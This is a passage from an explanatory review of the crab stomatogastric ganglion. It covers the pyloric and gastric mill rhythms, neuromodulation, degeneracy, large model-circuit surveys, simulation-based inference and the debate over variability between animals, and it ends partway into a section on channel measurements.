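# Degeneracy and neuromodulation in the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion, and what they mean for circuit explanations

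## The ganglion, its neurons and its rhythms

The stomatogastric ganglion (STG) is a cluster of about 26 to 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs, lobsters and their relatives. It produces two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm, with a cycle of about a second, filters chewed food and moves it towards the gut. The gastric mill rhythm, roughly ten times slower, moves the teeth inside the stomach that chew the food. Few neural circuits are better understood. Researchers can identify each neuron and know which ones connect, and the ganglion keeps producing its rhythms after they remove it from the animal.

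Two findings have made the ganglion important outside crustacean biology. First, very different cell and synapse properties can produce nearly the same rhythm. Second, chemical modulators can turn one fixed wiring diagram (the list of which neurons are connected, and by what kind of synapse) into several working circuits. Both findings challenge the idea that a circuit has one correct explanation. Researchers who try to explain trained artificial networks have run into a similar problem.

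### Where it sits and why it suits experiments

The stomatogastric ganglion (STG) lies above the stomach, inside a major artery, so blood carrying hormones constantly washes over it. In *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation*, Fickling, Cook and colleagues (2025) made use of this by bathing isolated ganglia in blood from fed and unfed crabs. The STG is part of a chain of four ganglia. In *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission*, Svensson, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2019) count at least 500 neurons in each of the two commissural ganglia, 15 to 20 in the oesophageal ganglion and 25 to 30 in the STG. Input from the other three ganglia reaches the STG through a single nerve, the stomatogastric nerve, which an experimenter can cut or block.

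Most STG neurons are motor neurons. In every animal of the species, each type sends its axon, the long output fibre, down a particular nerve to a particular stomach muscle. Powell, Haddad and colleagues (2021) name the cells on this basis in *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, as does everyone else in the field. The experimenter puts a fine electrode into a cell body and another on a motor nerve, then checks whether the spikes in the cell match spikes on the nerve. If they match on the nerve that serves the pyloric dilator muscles, the cell is a pyloric dilator (PD) neuron. Researchers can therefore ask how much a PD neuron differs from one crab to the next. That question hardly makes sense for a mammal's cortex, where nobody can find "the same" neuron in two animals.

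The crab *Cancer borealis*, the species in most of the experiments, has 26 or 27 STG neurons, and 22 of them take part in one rhythm or both. These are the ones that come up most often:

| Neuron | Copies in *C. borealis* | Role |
|---|---|---|
| AB (anterior burster) | 1 | Interneuron, with no muscle of its own; pyloric pacemaker |
| PD (pyloric dilator) | 2 | Motor neurons that burst together with AB |
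| LP (lateral pyloric) | 1 | Fires second in the pyloric cycle |
| PY (pyloric) | 5 | Fire third in the pyloric cycle |
| LG (lateral gastric) | 1 | Gastric mill; fires as the teeth move forward |
| Int1 (interneuron 1) | 1 | Gastric mill; alternates with LG |
| GM (gastric mill) | 4 | Gastric mill motor neurons |
| IC, VD (inferior cardiac, ventricular dilator) | 1 each | Fire in time with both rhythms |

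To remove the ganglion, Gutierrez and Grashow (2009), in *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection*, take out the whole stomach and then peel the nervous system off it under a microscope. Pinned in a dish and supplied with cold salt solution, the nervous system keeps producing its rhythms. Hamood, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal of Descending Modulatory Inputs*, kept such preparations healthy for up to several weeks and recorded from them continuously for days. Although the dish contains no food and no muscle to move, the activity resembles recordings from living animals.

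Neuroscientists use the term central pattern generator for a circuit that can make a rhythm without rhythmic input from the senses. The idea is older than work on the STG. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, trace it to Thomas Graham Brown, who showed in 1911 that a cat's spinal cord can produce the alternating contractions of stepping. Most of his contemporaries ignored him until the 1960s.

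### Channels, synapses and one equation

A neuron's membrane keeps the inside of the cell at a voltage usually some tens of millivolts below the outside. Ion channels are protein pores in the membrane that let through charged atoms such as sodium, potassium or calcium, and many open or close as the voltage changes. Sodium flowing in raises the voltage, and potassium flowing out lowers it. When these flows happen in quick succession, sodium first and then potassium, they produce a spike, a pulse of a few milliseconds that travels down the axon.

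Conductance measures how easily current flows. The *maximal* conductance of a channel type is the conductance it would have if every channel of that type were open, so it depends largely on how many of those channels are in the cell's membrane.

Most of the neurons in the table fire in bursts. In each burst, the membrane voltage rises in a slow wave, the cell fires a series of spikes on top of the wave, and then the voltage falls and the cell stops firing. Calcium currents help to raise the voltage, and potassium channels that open as calcium accumulates in the cell help to end the wave.

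Neurons influence each other through chemical synapses and electrical coupling. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a transmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell. An inhibitory synapse pulls the receiving cell's voltage down, away from the level at which the cell fires. In electrical coupling, current flows directly between two cells through pores called gap junctions, and strongly coupled cells burst together.

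All the chemical synapses among the pyloric neurons are inhibitory, as *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* notes. The circuit is still active because the pacemaker bursts on its own and because LP and PY fire on *rebound* from inhibition. Inhibition holds a cell at a low voltage, where some channels that favour firing become available again and the hyperpolarization-activated inward current switches on. When the inhibition fades, the voltage climbs past its resting level and the cell bursts.

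Modellers write this down as one equation per neuron:

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -\sum_i g_i\,a_i\,(V - E_i)\;-\;\sum_j g_{syn,j}\,s_j\,(V - E_{syn,j})$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the membrane and $C$ is its capacitance, the charge needed per unit change in that voltage. The first sum runs over the cell's channel types. For each type, $g_i$ is the maximal conductance and $a_i$ is the gating term, the fraction of channels open at that moment, which follows its own equations that depend on voltage and, for some channels, on calcium. $E_i$ is the reversal potential, the voltage at which that current changes direction. Every open channel moves $V$ towards its own $E_i$. Potassium's reversal potential is around −80 mV, so at −50 mV the bracket is +30, the minus sign makes the term negative, and the voltage falls. Sodium's is well above zero, so open sodium channels make the voltage rise.

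The second sum does the same for synapses. $g_{syn}$ is the strength of the synapse when fully active, $s$ is how active it is now, from 0 to 1, and $E_{syn}$ is the voltage towards which it pulls the receiving neuron. *Burst-to-burst information resetting in sequential rhythmic neural activity* (Sanchez-Martin, Elices and colleagues, 2026) sets $E_{syn}$ to −70 mV for synapses that release glutamate and −80 mV for those that release acetylcholine, which is why both inhibit. The level towards which $s$ moves rises with the sending neuron's voltage along an S-shaped curve, from about 5 per cent of full activation at −50 mV to half at −35 mV and 95 per cent at −20 mV. Once the sending neuron falls silent, $s$ decays with a time constant of about 40 milliseconds at glutamate synapses and 100 milliseconds at acetylcholine synapses.

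Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, model the pyloric circuit in this form with three neurons, each with nine currents, and seven synapses. (AB and the two PD neurons count as one cell, so the model has no electrical coupling.) This gives 34 maximal conductances. They hold everything else in the equations constant, so their models differ only in these 34 values. Animals also share the same wiring diagram and differ mainly in their maximal conductances, the $g$'s.

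### One pyloric cycle

When the pacemaker neuron, AB, depolarizes, the two PD neurons depolarize with it through their gap junctions, and all three burst. AB releases glutamate and the PD neurons release acetylcholine onto LP and PY, silencing both.

When the pacemaker's burst ends, the inhibition starts to wear off and LP rebounds first. How soon a follower recovers depends on how strongly it was inhibited and on its own mix of membrane currents, which together make PY start later. While LP fires, it inhibits both PY and the pacemaker. According to *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, the synapse from LP is the only feedback the pacemaker gets from its followers.

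The PY neurons recover next. They begin to burst despite inhibition from LP, and they inhibit LP in return, which stops it firing. They keep firing until AB and PD burst again and silence them, about a second after the cycle began. This cycle involves all seven synapses in the model: four from the pacemaker to its followers, one from LP back to the pacemaker, and one each way between LP and PY.

Researchers describe the rhythm by *phase*, the point in the cycle at which a neuron starts or stops firing, as a fraction of the period. They count from the start of the PD burst, so an LP neuron that begins 0.4 seconds into a one-second cycle has an onset phase of 0.4. Phase is more useful than time in seconds because the rhythm can run faster or slower and keep its proportions. In 123 intact preparations, Hamood and colleagues found that frequency averaged about 1.2 cycles per second and varied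 a good deal. A preparation's frequency was almost unrelated to the phase at which its LP neuron started firing (a correlation of 0.06), while the phases at which PD and LP stopped changed modestly with frequency. So when physiologists say that two crabs have "the same" pyloric rhythm, they mean that the neurons fire in the same order at similar phases, even if the rhythms run at different speeds.

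### The gastric mill and the neurons that modulate it

The gastric mill rhythm drives three teeth, which alternately move forward and draw back. Its published periods range from 5 to 20 seconds. The rhythm has no pacemaker like AB. Its core is a pair of neurons, LG and Int1, that inhibit each other and so take turns firing. In an isolated nervous system, the pair often produces no rhythm unless something triggers it.

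That something is usually a projection neuron, a cell whose body lies in another ganglion and whose axon comes down the stomatogastric nerve into the STG. The best known is modulatory commissural neuron 1 (MCN1), which releases GABA, a small transmitter molecule, and two peptides (short proteins), proctolin and CabTRP Ia. According to Svensson and colleagues, GABA excites Int1 within milliseconds, although in many other places it inhibits, and CabTRP Ia excites LG slowly, over seconds. Meanwhile AB inhibits Int1 once in every pyloric cycle, which briefly frees LG from Int1's inhibition. For several cycles LG only comes close to firing. Once the slow excitation has built up enough, LG bursts and the teeth move forward. Because LG starts its burst during one of these gaps in inhibition, the gastric mill period tends to be a whole number of pyloric cycles. Powell and colleagues found ratios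 close to 10 and 11 in one crab at two very different temperatures.

The two circuits overlap. The IC and VD neurons take part in both, and under some modulators a neuron can switch from one rhythm to the other.

Proctolin and CabTRP Ia are *neuromodulators*, substances that change the properties of neurons or synapses, and so how a circuit behaves, without changing which cells are connected. In the equation, a modulator alters conductances or how they open. These two peptides bind to different receptors but switch on the same voltage-dependent current, which Fournier and colleagues include as the ninth current in each of their model cells. Projection neurons release some modulators, and others arrive as hormones in the blood.

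Unlike the gastric mill rhythm, the pyloric rhythm usually continues without input from the other ganglia, but it slows. In experiments by Hamood and colleagues, cutting or blocking the stomatogastric nerve (decentralization) lowered the average frequency from 1.2 to 0.52 cycles per second within half an hour. Only 9 of 115 preparations stopped altogether. Many in the field had expected more to stop because the examples in published figures came disproportionately from preparations with weak rhythms, since a modulator's effect is easiest to see when the circuit is slow or silent.

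### From wiring to modulation

Donald Maynard described the lobster's pyloric circuit in "Simpler Networks" (1972), and he and Malcolm Dando mapped the stomach muscles and their nerves. In 1974, Allen Selverston and Brian Mulloney published the connections of the gastric mill neurons in the same ganglion. Selverston and others established the wiring by recording from pairs of cells, to see whether a spike in one changed the voltage of the other, and by deleting single neurons to see the effect.

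The circuit was attractive because it was small enough that researchers might work it out completely. A common view at the time was that hard-wired connections produced a specific and predictable output, so a complete wiring diagram should explain most of what the circuit did. Eve Marder, a graduate student whom Selverston introduced to the lobster ganglion in the summer of 1970 (Azvolinsky, *Circuit Dynamo*), began with its chemistry instead. *Women in Neuroscience* describes her doctoral project, which was to find out which transmitter each cell used. She found that PD neurons contained the enzyme that makes acetylcholine and LP neurons did not. She went on to study substances such as dopamine and serotonin, partly with Judith Eisen, and it became clear that the same connections could support different patterns of activity. The work on variability between circuits came later and relied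 heavily on computers, most famously in a survey of some 20 million model pyloric circuits.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

Biologists call it *degeneracy* when different structures, or different sets of parameters, perform the same function. The term does not imply decay. The genetic code is the standard example, since several different three-letter DNA sequences specify the same amino acid. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in a 2001 review that degeneracy occurs throughout biology, and they distinguished it from *redundancy*, in which identical copies do an identical job. *Degeneracy*, a later paper on robustness in living systems, adds that redundancy is typical of engineered systems and protects them only against a narrow range of problems. A spare pump helps if the first one breaks, but not if the fuel is bad, because bad fuel affects both pumps.

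The two PD neurons of one crab are nearly redundant because they have the same connections and burst at the same moment. Degeneracy occurs between crabs, whose PD neurons can produce much the same burst with different amounts of calcium and potassium conductance. It also occurs within a single crab, where electrical coupling creates parallel routes between neurons. Otopalik, Lane and colleagues (2017) point out in *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* that one neuron can often affect another by more than one path, so different mechanisms can produce similar changes in the output.

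Variation between crabs and parallel routes within one crab have different consequences, and researchers do not always distinguish them. Parallel routes can compensate for each other when one fails. Variation between animals gives a crab no such protection. It matters more to the experimenter, who may work out exactly how one animal makes its rhythm and then find that the explanation does not fit the next.

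Albantakis, Bernard and colleagues, in *The Brain's Best Kept Secret Is Its Degenerate Structure*, describe multiple sets of solutions that give "very similar system performance", but the definition leaves researchers to decide what counts as very similar. Fournier and colleagues reduce each model's rhythm to 11 numbers, based on measures such as duty cycle (the share of the period a cell spends bursting) and phase. Two circuits that match on all 11 could still differ in ways those numbers don't measure, including how they respond when conditions change.

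## Simulations that get one rhythm from many sets of parameters

Measuring several conductances in one living neuron is hard. In a model, a researcher can set every maximal conductance, observe the neuron's activity, and repeat this with a million other settings. Most of the early evidence for degeneracy in the STG came from such simulations, which began with single cells.

In *Global structure, robustness, and modulation of neuronal models* (2001), Mark Goldman and colleagues varied five maximal conductances of a model neuron and classified each version as silent, firing steadily or bursting. They found that large changes to several conductances together could leave the type of activity the same, while small changes to a few conductances in other combinations switched it. They reproduced some of these results in real STG neurons with a dynamic clamp, a device that measures a cell's voltage,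 calculates the current that simulated channels would pass at that voltage, and injects it.

Two years later Astrid Prinz, Cyrus Billimoria and Eve Marder published a much larger collection. They gave each of eight conductances six possible values and simulated all $6^8$ combinations, almost 1.7 million model neurons. A modeller who wanted a cell with particular behaviour could now look one up instead of adjusting a model by hand.

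### Why an average neuron may not work

Modelers had usually built a model neuron by measuring each conductance in a number of animals and using the averages. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, tested this method on simulated data, where they knew every value exactly, so measurement error could not explain a failure. They built 2,000 model neurons, each with five randomly chosen maximal conductances, and 164 of them fired exactly one spike at the top of each slow wave. They treated these 164 as if they were recordings of the same identified neuron in 164 animals and averaged each conductance. The model built from the averages fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

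Two of the five conductances explain most of what went wrong: sodium, and the delayed-rectifier potassium current, which brings the voltage down after a spike. Here are three of the one-spike cells and the average, in millisiemens per square centimetre:

| Model neuron | Sodium | Delayed-rectifier potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
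| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a cell needs enough sodium conductance to start it and enough potassium conductance to recover from the first. As a rough rule, suppose that a cell fires only once if its sodium conductance is below 150 *or* its potassium conductance is below 25. (These thresholds are only for illustration, since the real boundary also depends on the other three conductances.) Cell 1 fires once because its potassium conductance is low, cell 3 because its sodium conductance is low, and cell 2 because both are low. A cell with the average conductances of these three has a sodium conductance of 167 and a potassium conductance of 47. Both are above their thresholds, so the average cell fires more than once, although none of the three original cells does.

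On a graph with sodium on one axis and potassium on the other, the one-spike cells fill an L-shaped region. Their average lies outside it, in the open space between the two arms. If solutions were spread around a ring instead, their average would also lie outside the region, in the hole.

Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more models from within about one standard deviation of the average, but only 28 per cent fired one spike per burst. A histogram of either conductance alone would not have revealed the problem, because it shows a single group of cells, mostly with low values. The L shape appears only when both values come from the same cell, so an experimenter who measures sodium conductance in one batch of crabs and potassium conductance in another cannot recover it.

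Averaging sometimes works. In the same set of models, averaging the two-spike cells gave a two-spike cell, and the same was true for every larger number of spikes. Whether it works depends on the shape of the parameter region, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. Relying on a single example is also risky, and early circuit researchers often did so. According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, researchers once assumed that one clear recording of a connection between two identified neurons was enough to establish it for the whole species.

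### Twenty million pyloric circuits

In 2004 Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder asked the same question about the whole pyloric circuit. Their model has three cells with eight currents each. Fournier and colleagues later used the same circuit with a ninth current in each cell, the modulatory current.

The model contains 31 maximal conductances, 24 in the cells and seven at the synapses. Testing just five values of each would require simulating $5^{31}$ circuits, more than $10^{21}$. To avoid this, the team first selected five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY from the 2003 collection, all of which behaved like the real cells when isolated from the rest of the circuit. The pacemakers had to burst on their own every one to two seconds. The LP and PY candidates had to rebound after inhibition, LP within 250 milliseconds and PY after 300 to 500. Among the neurons that met these criteria,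 the team looked for varied ones.

They then gave each synapse a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, with 1 nanosiemens as an extra option for the three synapses onto PY. Zero means no synapse. At 100, the synapse holds the receiving cell near the reversal potential for as long as the input lasts. Four synapses with five possible strengths and three with six, combined with every choice of neurons, give

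$$\underbrace{5^4 \times 6^3}_{\text{synapse settings}} \times \underbrace{5 \times 5 \times 6}_{\text{neuron combinations}} = 135{,}000 \times 150 = 20{,}250{,}000.$$

Simulating and classifying them all took several months on a cluster of computers. Many circuits failed. Some had a cell that stayed silent or never stopped firing, some burst irregularly, and some produced three neat phases in the wrong order, with PY ahead of LP. The team applied progressively stricter tests to the rest:

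| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| "Pyloric-like": all three cells burst regularly; the pacemaker stops before LP starts; LP starts before PY and stops before PY does | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| "Pyloric": also within two standard deviations of the lobster average on each of 15 features | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| Within 10 per cent of one fast reference rhythm on all 15 features | 534 | under 0.01% |
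| The same, for a medium-speed reference | 633 | under 0.01% |
| The same, for a slow reference | 207 | under 0.01% |

The lobster averages came from recordings of 99 American lobsters (*Homarus americanus*). The 15 features include the period, the length of each cell's burst, the delays between bursts and the phases at which LP and PY start.

All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among the 452,516 pyloric circuits, and six of the seven synapses took every tested strength, including zero. In the three groups that met a stricter test, staying within 10 per cent of a reference rhythm, most synapses still ranged over all the tested values. In the paper's example, two circuits produce almost the same voltage traces, although every plotted conductance differs at least threefold between them.

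Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced quite different rhythms when their neurons differed, so a complete list of connections and their strengths would not have been enough to predict the output.

The survey also found limits on what could vary. The synapse from LP to PY exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the pyloric circuits and never exceeded 30. The pacemaker largely set the period. The fast, medium and slow groups contained different versions of the pacemaker but all versions of LP and PY. In isolation, the five pacemakers had periods between 1.46 and 1.64 seconds, and the periods of the pyloric circuits clustered at those five values or were longer.

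Other synapses had much more consistent strengths. In the pyloric circuits, LP tended to receive a strong fast (glutamate) synapse and a weak slow (acetylcholine) one from the pacemaker, while PY usually received a strong slow one. LP therefore escapes from inhibition first, which gives the correct firing order. Recordings from real ganglia had already suggested the same arrangement, along with a weak synapse from LP to PY and a relatively strong one from PY to LP. Nobody had put these strengths into the model, so the agreement is decent evidence that the simulated circuits resemble the real one in the ways that matter.

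Some of this variety follows from the number of parameters. The 15 features overlap heavily, because the duty cycles and phases are just the burst lengths and delays divided by the period. In a perfectly regular rhythm, the period, three burst lengths and two delays determine all 15. A circuit with 31 adjustable conductances and only these six numbers to match will usually have many solutions, as one equation in three unknowns does. The survey also showed that the solutions spread across nearly all of the range, which doesn't follow from the count, since they could all have been in one small corner.

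The 2.2 per cent figure is less meaningful because it is a share of points on an uneven grid, which has as many steps between 3 and 30 nanosiemens as between 10 and 100. A different grid, or a less careful choice of neurons, would have given another percentage. The team also applied each of the 15 ranges separately, so a circuit could pass with a combination of burst lengths and delays that none of the 99 lobsters had.

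Prinz and her co-authors called their circuits semi-realistic. Each model neuron is a single compartment, with none of the branching of a real cell. The model merges five to eight PY neurons into one, which removes any differences among them, and it leaves out electrical coupling and the IC and VD neurons. The grid is too coarse to show whether two working circuits belong to one continuous region or to separate regions. The team also tested the circuits under only one condition. They pointed out that requiring each circuit to keep working under various neuromodulators might eliminate many of them, and that some circuits with missing synapses might fail if their neurons were chaotic in isolation, as some real ones may be.

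Hooper's (2004) commentary on the work, *Multiple routes to similar network output*, described networks as able to tune themselves to many different combinations of parameters. The simulations establish that these combinations exist, but they include no tuning, so they leave open how an animal would arrive at one and whether different animals use different combinations at all. For some properties they may not, since *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* attributes similar phases to tight regulation of the synapses. The simulation team predicted that rhythms would differ less between animals than the conductances that produce them.

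### Searching for solutions and looking inside them

A survey wastes most of its effort on circuits that don't work. Alonso and Marder (2019), in *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior and different conductance*, searched for working neurons directly. They defined a score that gets smaller as a model's activity approaches a target, in this case one burst per second with the cell bursting for 20 per cent of the cycle:

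$$E = (1 - f)^2 + 100\,(0.2 - d)^2 + \left(\tfrac{n}{2} - b\right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the model's burst frequency, $d$ is its duty cycle, $b$ is the number of bursts in the simulation, and $n$ is the number of times the voltage falls past two thresholds near −50 mV. The last term is zero when the voltage crosses each threshold once per burst, which keeps the spikes well separated from the slow wave. A neuron that bursts 1.2 times a second with a duty cycle of 0.25, and crosses each threshold once per burst, scores 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29.

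A genetic algorithm then searches for conductance sets with lower scores. It starts with a random population of sets, keeps the lower-scoring ones, mixes and mutates them to make the next generation, and repeats. Alonso and Marder produced 1,000 bursting neurons this way and picked six for close study. The six burst at almost the same rate and for the same share of the cycle, but their conductances differ by as much as threefold.

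To see how the neurons did this, the two researchers introduced a plot called a *currentscape*. At each instant, it shows each current as a percentage of the total flowing into or out of the cell. It stacks these percentages as coloured bands along a time axis, under the voltage trace. The plot makes it easy to see that one type of potassium channel ends the burst in one neuron, while a different type contributes more to ending it in another. *Analysis of dendritic input currents during place field dynamics* later extended the method to currents that arrive from a neuron's branches.

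Currentscapes also show that maximal conductances alone can mislead about how much each current contributes. The A-type potassium current contributed more in one of the six neurons than in any other, although two others had higher maximal conductances for it. The current also depends on the voltage and on how many of the channels are open, and the neuron's other channels affect both.

The model neurons also responded differently when Alonso and Marder weakened the transient calcium current. With its conductance cut to 70 per cent of the original value, three of the six still burst, at different rates, and the other three fired steadily. With the current removed entirely, most fired steadily and one produced slow bursts that lasted half the cycle. Removing the delayed-rectifier potassium current, by contrast, had almost the same effect on all six. How much two models with matching rhythms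 differ in their response therefore depends on which current is removed.

Fournier and colleagues used the same approach for the three-cell circuit. Each run began with 1,000 random sets of conductances and continued for 300 generations. They repeated the search until they had 100 different models. The conductances had wide, lopsided distributions, while features of the rhythm such as LP's duty cycle had bell-shaped ones. This kind of search is good at finding solutions but poor at estimating how many exist, because the ones it finds are not guaranteed to represent the whole region of parameters that work.

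### Methods that return a distribution

Statisticians have a more systematic way to describe every parameter set that fits. Let $\theta$ stand for the 31 conductances and $x$ for the features of a recorded rhythm. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes how plausible each set of conductances is before seeing the recording, and the posterior, $p(\theta \mid x)$, describes how plausible it is afterwards. For a complicated simulator, nobody can write down a formula for the likelihood, $p(x \mid \theta)$, which is the probability that a given circuit would produce exactly this rhythm.

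Simulation-based inference gets around this by training a neural network on simulated examples. The researcher draws many sets of conductances from the prior and runs the simulator on each to get the corresponding features. The network learns from these pairs to take any set of features and output a probability distribution over conductances. The researcher then gives it the features of a real recording. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to the pyloric circuit and a rhythm recorded from a crab.

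They tested whether different working circuits are connected in parameter space, which the 2004 grid could not establish. Between two very different sets of conductances that both matched the recording, they found a continuous path along which the simulated rhythm survived. When they stepped off the path at right angles, the rhythm soon broke down. At least for those two solutions, then, the working circuits belong to one connected region, which is long in some directions and thin in others.

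At first, the method took 18 million simulations, nearly as many as the original survey, according to *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025). Many of these were wasted on circuits that never burst, for which a feature such as LP's starting phase has no value. Later methods work in rounds and use each round's estimate to choose which parameters to simulate next. *Sequential Neural Score Estimation* (2022) reports nine rounds totalling roughly 200,000 simulations, and by the last round 81 per cent of the simulated circuits had valid features. The 2025 work reduced the number of simulations further by reusing a network already trained on many other tables of data.

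A trained network can give confident but wrong estimates, so these methods need checking. One test is to simulate circuits with known conductances and use the network to infer them. If its estimates are well calibrated, the true values should fall inside its 90 per cent region about 90 per cent of the time. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, uses the pyloric circuit as an example. It averages the estimates of five networks trained on 3 million simulations and uses 300 further simulations for checks of this kind.

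Bittner, Palmigiano and colleagues (2021), in *Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference*, started from a property instead of a recording. The researcher states what the circuit should do and how much variation to allow, and the method finds the most spread-out distribution of parameters that meets the specification. Spread-out has an exact meaning here: among all distributions $q$ that satisfy the constraints, it picks the one with the highest entropy. In their example, a five-neuron STG model with a hub neuron between a fast pair and a slow pair, they asked for a hub frequency $\omega$ with

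$$\mathbb{E}[\omega] = 0.55 \text{ Hz}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\omega] = (0.025 \text{ Hz})^2,$$

and let two conductances vary, one for electrical coupling and one for the synapses onto the hub. Around the most probable setting, the distribution fell away steeply in one direction and gently in the other. Moving both conductances together along the gentle direction barely changed the hub's frequency, and a move of the same size along the steep one disturbed it. Bittner and colleagues read both directions from the curvature of the learned distribution, without running more simulations.

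A posterior expresses what a researcher can infer about one circuit from one rhythm, given a chosen prior and chosen features. If it is wide for some conductance, that conductance is not *identifiable* from the rhythm, meaning that more than one value fits the evidence. Crabs might still all have nearly the same value, because neither kind of distribution describes a population of crabs. Finding out whether they do requires measuring the conductance itself.

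### Do intrinsic or synaptic conductances matter more?

Once researchers have many working circuits, they can ask which parameters a rhythm depends on most. Studies of learning have long focused on changes in synapses. Fournier and colleagues compared synaptic changes with changes in the cells' own (intrinsic) conductances.

For each of their 100 models, they changed all 27 intrinsic conductances at once by random amounts, simulated the result, and used a classifier trained on 1,200 hand-labelled traces to decide whether the rhythm was still pyloric. They repeated this many times, with changes ranging from tiny to 100 per cent of the starting value, where a conductance could vanish or double. Then they did the same with the seven synapses. In every model, the rhythm survived changes to the synapses more often than changes of the same percentage to the intrinsic conductances.

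One reason is that inhibition saturates. A strong inhibitory synapse already holds its target near the reversal potential, so doubling its strength lowers the voltage only a little further. By contrast, a change in the balance of sodium and potassium can stop a cell from spiking. Fournier and colleagues note that excitatory synapses might behave differently, since extra excitation can activate other channels that amplify it. They would not assume the result holds for the cortex without a similar study there.

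The comparison is uneven, however, because it sets 27 intrinsic changes against seven synaptic ones. Even if every conductance had the same 3 per cent chance of breaking the rhythm when altered, independently of the others, the rhythm would survive 81 per cent of the synaptic trials ($0.97^7$) but only 44 per cent of the intrinsic ones ($0.97^{27}$). A second analysis avoids this problem by changing two conductances at a time. Fournier and colleagues mapped which values of each pair kept the rhythm pyloric, and it stayed pyloric over more of the map for synaptic pairs. This supports their conclusion, but the maps cover only two of the 100 models and three pairs of each kind.

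A study of the leech seems at first to suggest the opposite. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* (Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues, 2019) examines the neurons that drive the animal's two tubular hearts. Four inhibitory interneurons on each side control the motor neurons, which make one heart contract in a wave from rear to front while the other contracts almost all at once. Every few minutes the two sides swap patterns. The researchers had unusually complete recordings from six leeches, covering the firing of the interneurons and two of their target motor neurons, and the strength of every synapse between them. They had no measurements of the intrinsic conductances, so they used a model to ask what those would have to be.

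They fed each leech's recorded interneuron spikes into model motor neurons and tried to reproduce that leech's own output on 18 measures. With the synapses fixed at their measured average strengths, they failed for one leech. None of the 12,061 combinations of intrinsic conductances, electrical coupling and overall synaptic scale they tried came within range on every measure. When they let each synapse vary within one standard deviation of its measured strength, a single set of intrinsic conductances reproduced the output of all six leeches, as long as each leech had its own synaptic strengths.

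The intrinsic conductances still mattered. When Günay and colleagues held the new synaptic strengths fixed and varied the intrinsic conductances, only 1 to 13 per cent of the combinations worked, depending on the animal. They then tried the 122 combinations that worked for the most difficult leech in the other five, each with its own synapses, and 28 to 85 per cent still worked. So the cells have to be suitable, but they don't have to differ between leeches. It is not known whether they do differ in real leeches.

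The two studies also define failure differently. Fournier and colleagues counted a rhythm as intact if the cells burst in the right order with at least two spikes each. In one of their examples, changing the synapses slowed the rhythm and shifted its phases slightly, but the rhythm still counted as intact. Günay and colleagues rejected a model if the phase difference between its two motor neurons missed the target by more than 0.06 of a cycle. A synaptic change that shifts the timing but preserves the order would therefore pass Fournier and colleagues' test but could fail Günay and colleagues' test.

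The circuits also differ. In the pyloric model, the cells must generate the rhythm themselves, so a bad set of channels can abolish it. The leech motor neurons receive a recorded rhythm from outside, and the strengths of each cell's four inputs largely determine when it fires. It is reasonable to expect intrinsic conductances to matter most for whether a circuit oscillates, and synapses to matter more for exactly when the follower cells fire. Applying both measures of failure to the same model would test this directly.

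## Measurements of how much identified neurons differ between animals

In *Models wagging the dog* (2007), Nowotny, Szucs and two colleagues, including Selverston, who had helped to work out the ganglion's wiring, objected to the survey of 20 million circuits. They argued that a model can show that crabs could build the pyloric circuit in many ways, but not that they do. They questioned whether a database of models was the right tool for studying how nature builds a circuit, and they considered the matter still open. A statement filed with the paper at the University of Sussex goes further and calls the paper a refutation of the claim that anyone had shown such variety in nervous systems. The objection has force, since development or natural selection could confine living crabs to one small region of the model's grid.

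The critics also had experimental evidence. In *Consistent Dynamics Suggests Tight Regulation of Biophysical Parameters in a Small Network* (2006), Szűcs and Selverston blocked whole classes of channels or synapses in lobster ganglia and compared the rhythms that remained. If each lobster relied on its own mixture of currents, removing one current should affect the animals differently and make their rhythms less alike. The rhythms did not become significantly less alike, so Szűcs and Selverston inferred that lobsters keep their biophysical parameters close to common values.

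A uniform response to one drug does not rule out differences in the neurons' conductances. Alonso and Marder's six model neurons responded almost identically to the loss of one potassium current, although their conductances differed as much as threefold. Simulated pyloric circuits that keep working under a channel blocker or dopamine still differ widely in some parameters. Finding such differences requires measuring the conductances.

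### Channels and their messenger RNA

To measure a current, the experimenter usually puts two electrodes into the cell body and uses a *voltage clamp*, an amplifier that holds the voltage at a chosen level by injecting current. The injected current balances the current through the membrane. The experimenter must also separate the currents through different channel types. For example, holding the cell at −40 mV beforehand inactivates the A-type potassium channels, so subtracting a recording made with this step from one made without it gives the A-type current.

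Messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein, provides an independent check. After recording from a neuron, the experimenter can remove it and count the messenger RNA copies of several channel genes.

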